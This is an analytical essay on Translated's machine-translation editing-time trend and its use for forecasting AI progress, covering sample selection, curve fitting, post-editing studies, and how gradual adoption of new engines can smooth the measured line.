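Barnett pointed out that many AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s expected that solving chess would solve other tasks too. He accepted that larger models would do many impressive things, including some that nobody expected, but he could not see how a descendant of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would manage a corporation. A critic answered that the same reasoning would have ruled out human managers, since evolution did not prepare people to run corporations either. The critic added that a large enough model might learn the necessary reasoning, and that forecasters had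 already tried to estimate how large. Barnett compared this to Shannon claiming that enough brute-force search would solve translation. He argued that more computing power might help, but only if the method was right.

Another critic objected that Barnett's reasons would apply to almost any technology, from smartphones to reusable rockets, and that none of them led to a figure of 50 years. He agreed that they should lengthen a forecast, but perhaps by only five years. Barnett replied that he was contributing evidence that forecasters had neglected, not weighing all the evidence.

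He has since changed his view considerably. *Updating my AI timelines* (2022), published in the same month as Translated's press release, gave a median of about 2047 for transformative AI and a most likely date of around 2035. He defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by more than 30% in a year, or has a comparable effect, and he thought dangerous and highly competent general AI could arrive well before that. Using ChatGPT had persuaded him that language models could manage long chains of reasoning more easily than he had believed. He had also underestimated the gains from larger models, and he cut his estimate of the regulatory delay from 20 years to between 3 and 10. He did not cite progress in translation as a reason for the change.

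In 2023 Barnett wrote that he no longer agreed with parts of his argument about generality and would probably rewrite that section completely. He still thought people underrated regulation. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a later second-hand account, gives 2035–2040 as his median date for US economic growth to exceed 5% a year. His colleague Ege Erdil, who gave more weight to AI's failures at simple tasks that depend on context, expected this around 2055–2060.

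## What the editing-time data measure

Translated's line shows the average time particular translators took to edit particular machine-translated sentences. That average can fall because machine translation improves, but also because the translators, the texts or the editing software change. Its value as evidence depends on how the company chose the sample, and the predicted date depends on which curve one fits to the data.

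### The sample

Translated collected the edits in Matecat, a program that suggests a translation of each sentence for translators to check and correct. The company developed it with the Fondazione Bruno Kessler and two universities, partly with European Union money. Translators chose their own engine, so the line does not track any single engine.

Translated describes the 136,000 translators as its highest-performing freelancers, so they are not a cross-section of the profession. Its ranking system picks people for each job from more than 500,000 who have worked with the company. The texts range from literature to technical manuals and include speech transcripts, which translation engines still handled badly.

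From this material, the company kept only high-quality completed jobs translated into English, French, German, Spanish, Italian or Portuguese. It chose these six languages because they have plenty of training data and machine translation had already proved effective for them. Choosing languages by their results tends to make the trend look better, because it excludes languages in which engines had made little progress. But languages with less data also had more room to improve, so editing time across all languages might have fallen faster or more slowly than it did for these six.

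The figure of 2 billion refers to all the edits the company collected. Translated does not say how many remained after filtering.

### What the exclusions do to the trend

The company left out five further kinds of material. The table shows how each exclusion probably affects the average and the trend.

| Excluded material | Effect on the average | Likely effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences the translator did not change | Raises it | Understates improvement, because better engines produce more of them |
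| Sentences that took over 10 seconds per word | Lowers it | Understates improvement if bad drafts caused the delays |
| Sentences with a translation-memory match | Raises it | Understates improvement if more and more of the easy, repetitive sentences have a match |
| Adaptation between variants of one language, such as British and American English | Probably raises it | Little, unless its share of the work changed |
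| Jobs for large customers | Raises it | Unclear, because their customised engines may have improved faster or more slowly than others |

A translation memory is a database of earlier translations that offers the stored version when a similar sentence comes up. *98*, an analysis of about 957 million data points by the translation-software company Phrase, found that sentences with closer matches are quicker to edit. Translated had good reason to leave such matches out of its editing-time data, because the growth of these databases would otherwise have looked like progress in machine translation.

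Leaving out the unedited sentences is more of a problem, because those are the ones the engine got right, and a perfect engine would therefore produce no data. Suppose that 30% of words are in sentences that need no edit and take 1.0 second per word to check, and that the rest take 2.0 seconds. The true average is 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 2.0 = 1.7 seconds per word, but the reported average is 2.0. If the engine improves until 60% of words are in sentences that need no edit, and the rest still take 2.0 seconds, the true average falls to 1.4 but the reported average stays at 2.0.

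The exclusion also makes one second per word a strange target, because that is how long it takes to check a translation that needs no changes, and the line averages only sentences that needed some. A translator who reads a ten-word sentence at one second per word and then spends three seconds fixing a comma has a TTE of 1.3. An engine could therefore match a good colleague on almost every sentence while the reported average stayed well above the parity point.

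The forecast depends on the share of words that needed no edit. If that share was 10% in 2015 and 30% in 2022, the true average fell from 3.25 seconds to 1.7. A straight line through those values reaches one second about three years after 2022, compared with nearly five for the reported averages. These percentages are invented, and Translated has not published the real ones.

The ten-second limit removes the slowest sentences. If translators were slow because they had stopped to answer the phone, this removes only noise. But if they were struggling with terrible drafts, it removes more of the machine's failures from the early years than from the later ones. For example, if the removed sentences averaged 15 seconds per word and contained 5% of the words in 2015 and 2% in 2022, including them would raise the two averages to about 4.1 and 2.3 seconds per word. The fall between them would then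 be 1.8 seconds instead of 1.5.

Anyone who times translators needs a rule like this. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* reports one time of 1,482 seconds per word, or almost 25 minutes. It also uses a limit of ten seconds, but it applies the limit to the thinking time before the first edit, and it shortens longer pauses to ten seconds instead of deleting the sentence. It warns that the choice of filter significantly affects the result.

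Overall, the exclusions give little reason to suspect that Translated exaggerated the improvement, and several probably make it look smaller than it was. The choice of languages is the exclusion most likely to have inflated the trend.

### Better software, final quality and changes of staff

Translated acknowledges that, besides the machine's drafts, improvements to Matecat and the quality of the translations people deliver affect editing time, but it considers both effects negligible.

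The company argues that Matecat's effect is of a smaller order of magnitude than a typical TTE, and that the time translators spend on perfect translations has stayed stable. The stable time is useful evidence, because translators would have approved perfect translations faster if the program had simply become quicker to use. But it doesn't rule out improvements to functions that translators use only when they correct something, such as looking up a term. The argument from size is weaker. A tenth of an average between 2 and 3.5 seconds is 0.2 to 0.35 seconds, which is small compared with the average but would be 13–23% of the total fall since 2015.

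Experiments with newer editing aids tend to support the company. In *Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026), eight professionals edited English–Dutch machine translations with and without highlighted errors and suggested corrections. None of the aids made the group faster on average, although six of the eight believed the suggestions had sped them up. These aids differ from Matecat's, but the result shows that a feature translators like may save them no time.

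To judge quality, Translated relies on the steady error rate of its delivered translations, but a steady rate doesn't show that translators were equally thorough throughout. If drafts contained 100 errors per thousand words in 2015 and translators left 10, they caught 90%. If they also left 10 of the 50 errors that Translated counted in 2022, they caught only 80%. Some of the time saved could therefore come from less thorough checking. Alternatively, the errors in better drafts may be harder to find.

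van Tellingen and colleagues tested how well professionals find serious errors by planting some in the drafts, such as a missing negation. Without highlights, the translators fixed only 62.5% of them. With highlights, they fixed between 84% and 91%. The missed errors don't show that checking became less careful over the years, but they do show that a translator can finish a draft quickly and leave serious mistakes in it.

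Translated's reply does not cover changes in who did the work. Translators differ greatly in speed, and those differences last. In *QE4PE* (2025), another experiment with highlighted errors, the translators who were fastest at the start generally remained so, whichever kind of highlighting they used. If half of the words go to people who average 2.5 seconds per word and half to people who average 1.5, the overall average is 2.0. If the faster group's share rises to three quarters, the average falls to 1.75 with no improvement in the engine, which is more than a year's progress on Translated's trend line.

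Such a shift is plausible because the company ranks translators partly on whether they deliver on time, which may favour fast workers. Translators also get better at post-editing with practice. Translated could test both explanations by publishing separate trends for people who worked throughout the period and for each year's newcomers.

### Three curves through two points

Many curves pass through the two published averages, 3.5 seconds in 2015 and 2.0 in 2022. The table compares three such curves, where *t* is the number of years since 2015.

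| Curve | Formula for the average | Average halfway, at *t* = 3.5 | Fall in the first year | Fall in the seventh year | Time after 2022 to reach 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.5 − 0.214*t* | 2.75 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 4.7 years |
| Exponential decay towards zero | 3.5*e*^(−0.080*t*) | 2.65 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 8.7 years |
| Exponential decay towards 1.0 | 1 + 2.5*e*^(−0.131*t*) | 2.58 | 0.31 | 0.14 | Never (1.1 after 17.6 years) |

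On the straight line, editing time falls by the same number of seconds every year. With decay towards zero, it falls by the same percentage every year, about 7.7%. With decay towards 1.0, the slowing curve from Logrus Global's objection, the time above one second falls by about 12% a year. Starting from the end of 2022, the straight line reaches one second in 2027 and decay towards zero reaches it in 2031. Decay towards 1.0 is still at 1.1 seconds in 2040.

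Matching the two published averages is no evidence for any of these curves, because each formula has two adjustable constants, a starting value and a rate, and can pass exactly through any two falling values above one second. Even halfway between the two dates, the highest and lowest curves are only 0.17 seconds apart.

The full series is more informative because the curves differ in how the yearly improvement changes. The improvement stays the same on the straight line but drops by more than half in seven years on the curve that levels off at one second. ModernMT graphs the whole series, and Translated calls the trend "surprisingly linear", so there was apparently no obvious slowdown before 2022. That counts against the curve that levels off at one second, and less strongly against decay towards zero, which bends more gently.

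Measuring the bend properly would require the yearly averages as numbers, with estimates of their uncertainty and separate figures for each language and engine. A change of staff that lowered the later averages by a tenth of a second could make a slowing trend look straight. Data from after 2022 would help more, because the curves spread apart. By the end of 2025 they predict 1.36, 1.57 and 1.68 seconds, a gap almost twice as wide as the largest one before 2022. However, the company Translated later changed its measure.

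The straight line must eventually bend, because translators need time to read. If it didn't, the average would reach zero about nine years after 2022. The forecast depends on the line staying straight until it reaches one second and then levelling off quite suddenly. A gradual slowdown as the average approaches the time needed for reading seems at least as likely.

### Independent studies of post-editing speed

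Other researchers have timed post-editing, but mostly at a single point in time and with a few engines, so their results can't confirm the slope of Translated's line. They do help show whether better machine translations take less time to edit, and how much this depends on the editors and languages.

*Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) analysed the largest of these data sets. The data came from TranslateMedia, another translation company, and covered 90 million words that 879 linguists translated or revised in 11 language pairs between January 2019 and June 2021. On average, translators worked 66% faster when they edited a machine translation than when they translated from scratch. The difference ranged from 130% faster for English-to-French translation to 7% slower for English-to-Swedish.

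Project managers decided which texts were suitable for post-editing and probably chose easier ones, so these percentages do not isolate the effect of machine translation. Revisers, who check a translation after the first linguist has finished, also worked 38% faster on post-edited texts than on human translations. Terribile suggests that the post-edited texts may have been more straightforward or that revisers may have checked them less carefully.

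Her data also show how much outliers can change the result. Across all English–Polish jobs, post-editing appeared to be 18% faster than translating from scratch. When she removed outliers, which made up 11% of the post-editing jobs, it became about 4% slower. At least one outlier, at 9,721 words an hour, must have been an error, because that is close to the fastest anyone could read both texts and the translator had also made corrections. Others could have been genuine. An overall average like Translated's can hide such differences between languages.

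The middle half of TranslateMedia's post-editing jobs took between 2.5 and 6.8 seconds per word, converted to Translated's units. Over the same years, Translated's straight-line trend falls from about 2.6 seconds per word to 2.2, roughly the speed of the fastest quarter of TranslateMedia's jobs. The samples differ too much to compare directly. For example, TranslateMedia's post-editors worked mostly on marketing texts, and its figures include sentences with translation-memory matches.

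Terribile's revision times are more useful, because they measure how long it takes to check a colleague's ordinary work. For human translations, the middle half of revision jobs took between 0.9 and 3.0 seconds per word, so one second is near the fast end of that range. A machine whose drafts took 1.5 seconds per word to check would already compare well with many professionals.

The study of English–Czech translation that capped thinking time at ten seconds compared different engines directly. Fifteen professionals edited translations of 99 passages of news, legal, financial and technical text. The drafts came from human translation and 13 engines, of which 11 were research engines and the other two were Google and Microsoft. Editing took 3.2 seconds per word for the human translation and between 4.1 and 8.3 for the machine drafts, depending on the engine. Translating from scratch took 6.0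 seconds per word, less than editing the drafts of six of the 13 engines.

Automatic quality scores did not predict these editing times well. Output from the engine with the lowest BLEU score took 5.1 seconds per word to edit, while output from an engine with nearly the highest score took 6.5. Among the eight best engines, an extra BLEU point was associated with about half a second less editing time per word, but across all the engines it was associated with slightly more editing time. The researchers concluded that the link between the quality of neural translation and editing time is weak and not straightforward.

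Some of that weakness probably comes from the small sample. Only one person edited each engine's version of a document, so a slow editor could make a good engine look bad. Translated's data are much better in this respect, because averaging over a huge number of edits largely removes the problem. BLEU is also a flawed measure of quality, so a weak link between BLEU and editing time doesn't prove that better translations fail to save time.

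A second stage of the experiment casts doubt on editing time as a test of parity. Seventeen reviewers checked the edited texts, mixed with some unedited ones. They spent 4.0 seconds per word on one engine's unedited output and 5.3 on the unedited human translation. Judged by time alone, the engine had passed parity in 2021, even though the reviewers found more or worse errors in its version, which scored 0.83 severity points per sentence, compared with 0.59 for the human translation. In the first stage, professionals had taken 8.0 seconds per word to edit the same engine's drafts. The reviewers had instructions to fix only true errors, so part of the difference may come from how much correction people thought the job required.

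*Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (Läubli, Amrhein and colleagues, 2019) tested four in-house translators at a Swiss bank. Each translated two texts with machine translation and two without it, using their normal translation memories and terminology databases throughout. With machine translation, the two who worked from German into French produced 60% more words per hour. The two who worked into Italian produced only 9% more, a difference that could easily be chance, and one of them became slower.

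The French engine was trained on about twice as much banking text, which may explain part of the gap between the languages. Experts who did not know which texts were machine-assisted rated the overall quality of those texts equal or slightly better. With only two people per language, the percentages are weak evidence, but they fit Terribile's finding that the benefit varies widely.

### Editing times with large language models

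Translated's published series ended just as large language models came into general use, so newer experiments are a better guide to editing drafts from these models. In *Machine translation for language access in government settings*, 27 professionals translated legal documents from English into Spanish using drafts from GPT-4, DeepL and Google Translate. Post-editing was significantly faster than translating from scratch, and the final quality was similar. GPT-4 also received higher quality scores than the two conventional engines.

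*Extending CREAMT* (Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues, 2025) used much harder material, passages from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*, which is full of invented words. Four literary translators worked from English into Italian. Editing GPT-4's drafts took them 64 minutes in total, and editing drafts from Mistral, a smaller model that the researchers had trained further on fiction, took 87. Translating from scratch took 116 minutes, and editing the drafts of the older GPT-3.5 took 120.

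GPT-3.5's drafts needed slightly fewer changes than GPT-4's but took almost twice as long to edit, which supports Translated's decision to measure time. But the researchers' software let translators read the text before the clock started, so the figures may leave out some of the reading time. The order of the models could also change with a different group of four translators.

The best test of whether more powerful models save more time is a randomised experiment by Merali (2024), reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Merali assigned 300 professional translators to use one of 13 language models or no AI while translating short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Tasks took about 10 minutes without AI and just under 7 with it. For every tenfold increase in a model's training computation, translators finished 12.3% faster, and their grades also rose. Because the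 assignment was random, differences between translators are a much less likely explanation for the faster times here than in Translated's records.

People who were faster than the median on a first task without AI saved only 4.9% per tenfold increase, while slower people saved 21.1%. If that pattern holds for Translated's selected freelancers, their editing times understate how much ordinary translators gain from better engines.

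Merali's calculation also resembles Translated's hypothesis that each doubling of resources removes the same number of seconds. It converts a 12.3% saving per tenfold increase in computation into 22.7% for a 70-fold increase, which is correct if each tenfold increase removes the same amount of time. If each one instead removed 12.3% of the remaining time, the saving would be 21.5%. The two results are close over that range but diverge for larger increases. Halving the time for a task would take about 12,000 times as much computation if the savings add up, and about 190,000 times as much if they compound.

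## Whether gradual adoption by translators produced the smooth line

Translated expected Time to Edit to drop each time a new generation of translation engine arrived, but found a smooth decline. It suggested that the effect of each new model had "likely been distributed over time" because translators could adopt upgrades when they wanted.

If gradual adoption helped produce the smooth line, then the line reflects both how fast the engines improved and how fast translators switched to better ones, and only the engines' improvement is a measure of progress in AI.

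### How gradual switching hides a jump

In any year, the average editing time depends on which engines translators use and how long each engine's drafts take to edit:

average TTE = *s*₁*T*₁ + *s*₂*T*₂ + *s*₃*T*₃ + …

Here *T*₁ is the editing time per word with the first engine, *s*₁ is that engine's share of all the words edited that year, and so on for the other engines. The shares add up to 1. The average can fall in a year when no engine improves, because people move to an engine whose drafts take less time to edit.

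Suppose engine A's drafts take 3.5 seconds per word to edit. Engine B is released in 2017, and its drafts take 2.6 seconds per word. Engine C is released in 2019, and its drafts take 2.0. None of the engines changes after its release.

| Year | Share of A (3.5 s) | Share of B (2.6 s) | Share of C (2.0 s) | Average TTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 3.28 |
| 2018 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 2.96 |
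| 2019 | 20% | 65% | 15% | 2.69 |
| 2020 | 10% | 50% | 40% | 2.45 |
| 2021 | 5% | 30% | 65% | 2.26 |
| 2022 | 0% | 10% | 90% | 2.06 |

The 2019 average, for example, is 0.20 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 2.6 + 0.15 × 2.0 = 2.69 seconds. The technology improved in two jumps, of 0.9 and 0.6 seconds, but the average never fell by more than about 0.3 seconds in a year. The averages in between all lie within 0.1 seconds of a straight line from the first to the last. Someone who saw only the last column would have little reason to suspect any jumps.

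The same person would also make a bad forecast. The average falls by about 0.24 seconds a year, so a straight line would reach one second a little over four years after 2022. But once the last 10% of the work moves to engine C, the average stays at 2.0 seconds until someone builds a better engine.

If translators had switched quickly to each new engine, the jumps would have remained visible. Suppose 90% of the work moves to each new engine in its first year and the rest in its second. The average then drops from 3.5 seconds in 2016 to 2.69 in 2017, barely moves in 2018, drops again to 2.06 in 2019, and stays at 2.0 from 2020 onwards. The smooth line therefore rules out large jumps that nearly everyone adopted at once.

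The standard account of how technologies spread makes slow switching plausible. A few people try a new tool early, most follow once they have seen it work for others, and the rest come late or never. The share of users then traces an S-shaped adoption curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A common formula for it is:

*s*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *m* is the date when half of the users have switched, and *k* sets how fast they switch. If *k* is 1.1, the share who have switched rises from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% in successive years.

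However, a single S-curve does not produce a straight line. If translators moved in this way from an engine at 3.5 seconds to one at 2.0, the average would fall by 0.23 seconds in the first of those four years, by 0.38 in each of the next two, and by 0.23 in the last, with much smaller falls before and after. The invented example looks straighter because engine C starts to spread just as the move to engine B is slowing down. Gradual adoption spreads each jump over several years, but a straight line over seven years also requires jumps of suitable sizes at suitable times.

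### The dates of Translated's engines

Gradual adoption fits some parts of the observed line better than others. The data come from Google's engines until translators switched to ModernMT's, which Translated introduced in 2018 and describes as "quickly becoming the preferred choice of almost all our translators".

The word "quickly" fits poorly with an explanation that depends on slow switching. Suppose that 90% of the work had moved to the 2018 engine by the end of 2019. On the straight line, the average fell by about another 0.64 seconds over the next three years. Moving the remaining 10% to an engine that saved a whole second per word would have lowered the average by only 0.1 seconds. More than half a second of the fall must have come from something else, and the article mentions no newer engine. Switching could explain more of the fall if "quickly" meant three or four years, but that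 would be an odd use of the word.

Gradual adoption also doesn't easily explain the earliest years. Translated describes a decline at the same rate since 2014, before neural translation was available to the public. Translators could choose their engine, so some may have been switching from worse statistical systems to Google's. But if most already used Google's, switching can't explain much of the fall before late 2016.

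Translators' freedom to choose when to upgrade may also have mattered less than the company suggests. When a provider replaces the model behind an online service, all its users usually get the new one at the same time. Translators can delay switching from Google to ModernMT, but they can delay a change to Google's own model only if Google keeps the old version available.

Gradual adoption is therefore most convincing as an explanation for the middle of the series, roughly 2016 to 2019, when sudden drops would be most expected. It could explain why the arrival of neural translation and then of ModernMT didn't cause any. Something else probably kept the line falling before and after those years.

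### Other explanations for a smooth line

Improvement within each generation of engines could also explain the smooth line. Developers retrain an engine on more data and fix common errors long after its release, so Google's neural engine changed between 2017 and 2018. The first version of a new generation may also be only slightly better than the last version of the old one, and pull ahead over the following years. In that case, there was no large jump in quality for slow adoption to smooth out.

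Engines that learn from corrections, as ModernMT's does, could have the same effect with even smaller steps. If a translator corrects the name of a machine part on page 2, the engine can use the right name on page 3, and corrections accumulate from job to job. This explanation fits the years after 2018 well, when nearly everyone was using such an engine. It would also make adoption and quality hard to separate, because each new user supplies corrections that may improve everyone else's drafts.

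New engines may also reach different languages at different times. If a neural version comes out for Spanish in one year and for Portuguese in the next, each language has its own drop, but the average over both has two smaller ones. Weber (2020), in *The 2020s political economy of machine translation*, expected all languages to improve greatly over the following decade, but some more than others, because engines learn from existing translations and most languages have few. This difference in data probably explains little of Translated's line, which covers only translation into six languages with plenty of data. But the source language can vary, and an engine may get better at translating into English from French before it does from Estonian.

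Translators who switched from statistical to neural engines also had to learn to look for a different kind of error. Statistical engines often produced visibly garbled sentences, while neural engines tend to write fluently even when they get the meaning wrong. A translator may therefore need months to get the full benefit of a better engine. Editing time would then fall gradually after a sudden improvement in drafts, even if everyone switched on the same day.

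A changing mix of texts could also have smoothed the line. Alon Lavie, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and an executive at a machine translation company, told Lee that people at first considered post-editing viable only for very specific types of content, and later for most types. If better engines led translators to use machine drafts for harder texts, those texts would have raised the average while the engines were lowering it. A large improvement in the engines could then look like a modest one spread over several years.

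Translated's hypothesis about exponentially growing resources implies that the engines themselves improved at a steady rate. If they did, there were no sudden jumps for gradual adoption to smooth out. The company offers both explanations without discussing how they fit together. They are compatible if growing resources determined the average rate of improvement over many years, while new designs made progress uneven in the short run and slow adoption evened it out.

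### How to tell the explanations apart

The combined average can't distinguish between these explanations, but more detailed records could. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone is true.

| Explanation | Average TTE on a single engine | A translator's TTE around a switch of engine |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual adoption | Flat | Drops at the switch, on a different date for each person |
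| Updates within a generation | Falls in small steps, on the same dates for all users | Falls with each update, whether or not she switches |
| Learning from corrections | Falls steadily on engines that learn, not on others | Keeps falling after a switch to an engine that learns |
| Staggered release by language | Drops on a different date for each language | Drops when the new version reaches her language |
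| Translators' own learning | Falls with each person's experience, not with the calendar | Falls slowly after the switch, and may rise at first |

Translated should be able to produce such figures, since its software would need only a record of which engine supplied each draft. With TTE by engine, it could split each year's change into two parts:

change in average TTE = Σ (mean share × change in time) + Σ (mean time × change in share)

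Σ is the sum over all engines, and each mean is the average of the two years. The first sum is the effect of engines' drafts becoming quicker to edit, and the second is the effect of switching engines.

Suppose that in one year 60% of the work uses an old engine at 3.0 seconds and 40% uses a new one at 2.4, for an average of 2.76. A year later, the shares are 40% and 60%, and the times have fallen to 2.9 and 2.2, for an average of 2.48. The first sum, for changes within each engine, is 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.15. The second, for switching between engines, is 2.95 × (−0.2) + 2.3 × 0.2 = −0.13. Switching therefore accounts for slightly less than half of the total fall of 0.28 seconds, whereas it accounts for the whole fall in the example with engines A, B and C.

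Even this calculation would not separate the translators' own learning from better drafts, because both reduce the time on a given engine. Comparing each translator's times before and after a switch would help, but translators choose when to switch. Those who expect to gain most probably switch first, so their savings would overstate how much the new engine helps everyone else. The company could avoid this by giving translators the new engine on randomly chosen dates. It could also keep an old engine unchanged and occasionally use its drafts. If today's translators edited those drafts faster than earlier translators did, that would show that the translators or their software had improved.

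### How quickly translators take up new tools

The available surveys don't record how Translated's freelancers moved between engines. Most measure whether people use machine translation at all, and everyone in the company's records already did. The surveys can still help show whether translators generally take months or years to change tools.

Translators took years to adopt neural machine translation. The European Language Industry Survey (ELIS) questions translators and translation companies every year. Slator's *European Translation Survey 2022* (2022) gives its results for 2022, the year of Translated's forecast and about six years after Google began using neural networks for translation. Slightly more than 70% of independent translators used machine translation in their work, but half of those used it only occasionally, which leaves about 35% who used it more often.

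*Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) cites a 2022 survey by the French translators' association in which 57% of respondents turned down paid post-editing because they found it uninteresting or badly paid. For those who accepted it, post-editing made up about 20% of their business. If the two groups had similar amounts of work, it made up no more than about 9% of all respondents' work.

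These reasons show that a lag in adoption can have little to do with the engine's quality. A translator who refuses post-editing because of the rates will not change her mind when the drafts improve slightly, but she may if clients pay more or stop offering other work. Quality did matter to some translators, who told Lee that they had stopped taking post-editing jobs because fixing the drafts took more work than starting from scratch.

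Translators' use of machine translation then rose quickly. ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) found that 69% of independent professionals used it on their own initiative, up from 58% a year earlier. The share who used it in at least half of their projects rose from 16% to 29%. Translation companies used it in 50% of their projects, up ten percentage points from a year earlier. The survey had 1,322 participants, mostly freelancers and small companies in Europe, and ELIS Research warns that the answers are opinions that nobody can verify. The 69% also can't be compared directly with the 70% from 2022, which was not limited to use on translators' own initiative.

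In the same survey, the share of participants who had machine translation in place had stopped growing, but the number of projects in which they used it rose significantly. Counting users can therefore be misleading. The averaging formula uses shares of words, which can keep changing for years after almost everyone has tried a new engine, so the average editing time can still be falling when the S-curve of users is nearly flat.

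Estimates of how much of translators' work involves machine translation vary widely. Independent professionals in the 2025 ELIS survey put the figure at 54%. In a British survey from the same year, which Bowker and Rodrigues also cite, post-editing made up 23.5% of respondents' work on average. Almost two thirds of respondents put it below 25%, while nearly a fifth put it above half. Part of the gap between the surveys may come from their wording, because a translator can use a machine's draft in a job that her client pays for as ordinary translation rather than post-editing.

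Bowker and Rodrigues ran their own survey in November and December 2025, asking members of Quebec's professional association whether their work had shifted towards post-editing. Of the 187 who answered, more agreed than disagreed, but a minority were neutral or had noticed no such shift. Most respondents had more than ten years of experience, and only 18% of the association's members started the survey, so the results may not reflect younger translators.

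Large language models spread in a similar way but started faster. ELIS Research's 2025 survey put AI use by translation companies at 34%, a little over two years after ChatGPT's release. Generative AI was the only technology that more participants had introduced since the previous year, and they used it most often as an alternative to conventional machine translation or for editing and checking. Academic studies describe more caution. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the 19 professionals interviewed, across 11 languages, were careful about adopting new tools. *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (2026) concludes from industry data that translators still used generative AI mainly in supporting roles. But it relies partly on a survey of 252 professionals that describes practice in 2023, and it notes that use has probably grown since.

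The answer also depends on what counts as adoption. According to ATC (2026), a British trade association, almost every language company now uses AI, but they vary widely in how and how much they use it. ATC divides them broadly into "Innovators" and "Followers", much as the S-curve would suggest. DeepL's *Manual translation processes still stifling enterprises despite surge in AI spending* (2026) found that only 17% of businesses in five large economies had deployed large language models or AI agents for translation, while 35% still translated entirely by hand. DeepL sells translation software, so it benefits if businesses believe they are behind.

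The 2026 edition of ELIS describes the industry's transition as "uneven and progressing at different speeds across the market", as quoted in *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026) by CIOL, a British association of linguists. CIOL also quotes a translator who thinks the only responsible way to use AI in translation is not to use it. Some people never switch, so an adoption curve can level off well below 100%. *Technology adoption among Danish translators* (Flanagan, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) cites adoption of just over 80% even for computer-assisted translation tools, which are much older than neural translation.

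The surveys support the idea that translators take years to change how they work, but probably overstate the delay among Translated's freelancers. A translator who starts post-editing has to accept a different kind of job, often at a lower rate, whereas one who already post-edits in Matecat can just switch engines. Sometimes the client chooses the engine. In the 2025 survey, clients had run 24% of independent professionals' projects through machine translation before sending them out, so the delay for that work depends on how quickly clients change engines.

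### What a lag does to the forecast

Suppose the best available engine takes *F*(*t*) seconds per word at time *t*, and translators are always *L* years behind it. The measured average is then *F*(*t* − *L*). If *F* falls by *b* seconds every year, the average also falls by *b* seconds every year but stays *bL* seconds above *F*(*t*), so a constant lag shifts the line without changing its slope. If some translators lag more than others, only their mean lag affects the average, as long as *F* is a straight line.

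If the average lagged the best engine by a constant two years and fell at the measured 0.214 seconds a year, the best engine was about 0.43 seconds ahead. At the end of 2022 it would have taken 1.57 seconds when the average was 2.0, and it would reach one second two years before the average. That earlier date is the better estimate of when AI can work at that speed, while the average is more useful for predicting when translators will.

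A changing lag is a more serious problem because it alters the slope. In the table, all three cases produce the same measured line, from 3.5 seconds in 2015 to 2.0 at the end of 2022. The lag changes evenly over those seven years and then stays at its final value.

| Lag in 2015 and 2022 | Yearly improvement of the best engine | Best engine at the end of 2022 | Years until the best engine reaches 1.0 | Years until the average reaches 1.0 |
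|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years, then 2 years | 0.21 s | 1.57 s | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 3 years, then 1 year | 0.17 s | 1.83 s | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 year, then 3 years | 0.30 s | 1.10 s | 0.3 | 3.3 |

In the second case, translators caught up on nine years of engine development in seven years, so the measured line fell faster than the technology improved. That can't continue indefinitely, because nobody can use an engine before it exists. Once the lag stops shrinking, the average falls more slowly, even if the engines keep improving at the same rate. In the third case, the technology improved faster than the measured line fell, and the best engine is already close to one second.

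The evidence on uptake slightly favors a shrinking lag. Translated's freelancers moved to the 2018 engine "quickly", and translation companies seem to have adopted large language models faster than independent translators adopted neural translation. If the lag did shrink, the straight-line forecast was somewhat too early. But the surveys cover different groups with different questions, and most describe years after the line ended, so this is a weak reason to prefer the second row to the first.

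The lag also delays signs of a slowdown. In the example with engines A, B and C, no engine improved after 2019, yet the average kept falling for another three years. Translated's line could also have continued for some time after progress had slowed, just as it could have failed to show a breakthrough until enough translators used it. Subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't have corrected for the lag, because the gap between the best engine and the average changes. In the example, it shrank from 0.69 seconds in 2019 to 0.06 in 2022.

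Two large jumps with slow adoption can produce average editing times within a tenth of a second of those produced by steady improvement with immediate adoption. The smooth line is about equally likely in both cases, so it is hardly evidence about whether AI advances gradually or in jumps. It does support the view that AI affects translators' work gradually, since editing time measures those effects fairly directly and fell without a sudden break. People who expect abrupt advances in what AI can do could accept that and still expect the next engine to be much better than the last.

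## Whether translation improves together with general ability

Even a perfect record of progress in translation would help forecast general AI only if the two improve together for a reason that will last. For example, between the ages of three and twelve, a child's shoe size and vocabulary both grow steadily because both depend on age, so either is a fair guide to the other. A few years later, the child's feet stop growing while their vocabulary continues to grow, so shoe size is no longer a good guide to vocabulary.

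Translation and general AI would be likely to keep improving together if the same thing drove progress in both. One possible shared cause is computing power, which helps every kind of machine learning. A stronger candidate is the general-purpose model, which developers train for many tasks, so one improvement can make it better at translation and much else. The systems behind Translated's trend line could only translate, so evidence that different abilities improve together has to come from other models, most of them newer.

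### The general factor in benchmark scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this tendency with a general factor, a single score that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between people's results. They find it using factor analysis, which researchers have also applied to language models, with benchmarks in place of mental tests.

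A simplified case shows what the results mean. If *k* tests all correlate with one another to the same degree, *r*, the share of the differences that one combined score can explain is:

share = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

With five unrelated tests, *r* is 0 and the share is still 20%, even though the combined score is meaningless. The share is 60% if *r* is 0.5, and it reaches 90% only when *r* is almost 0.9.

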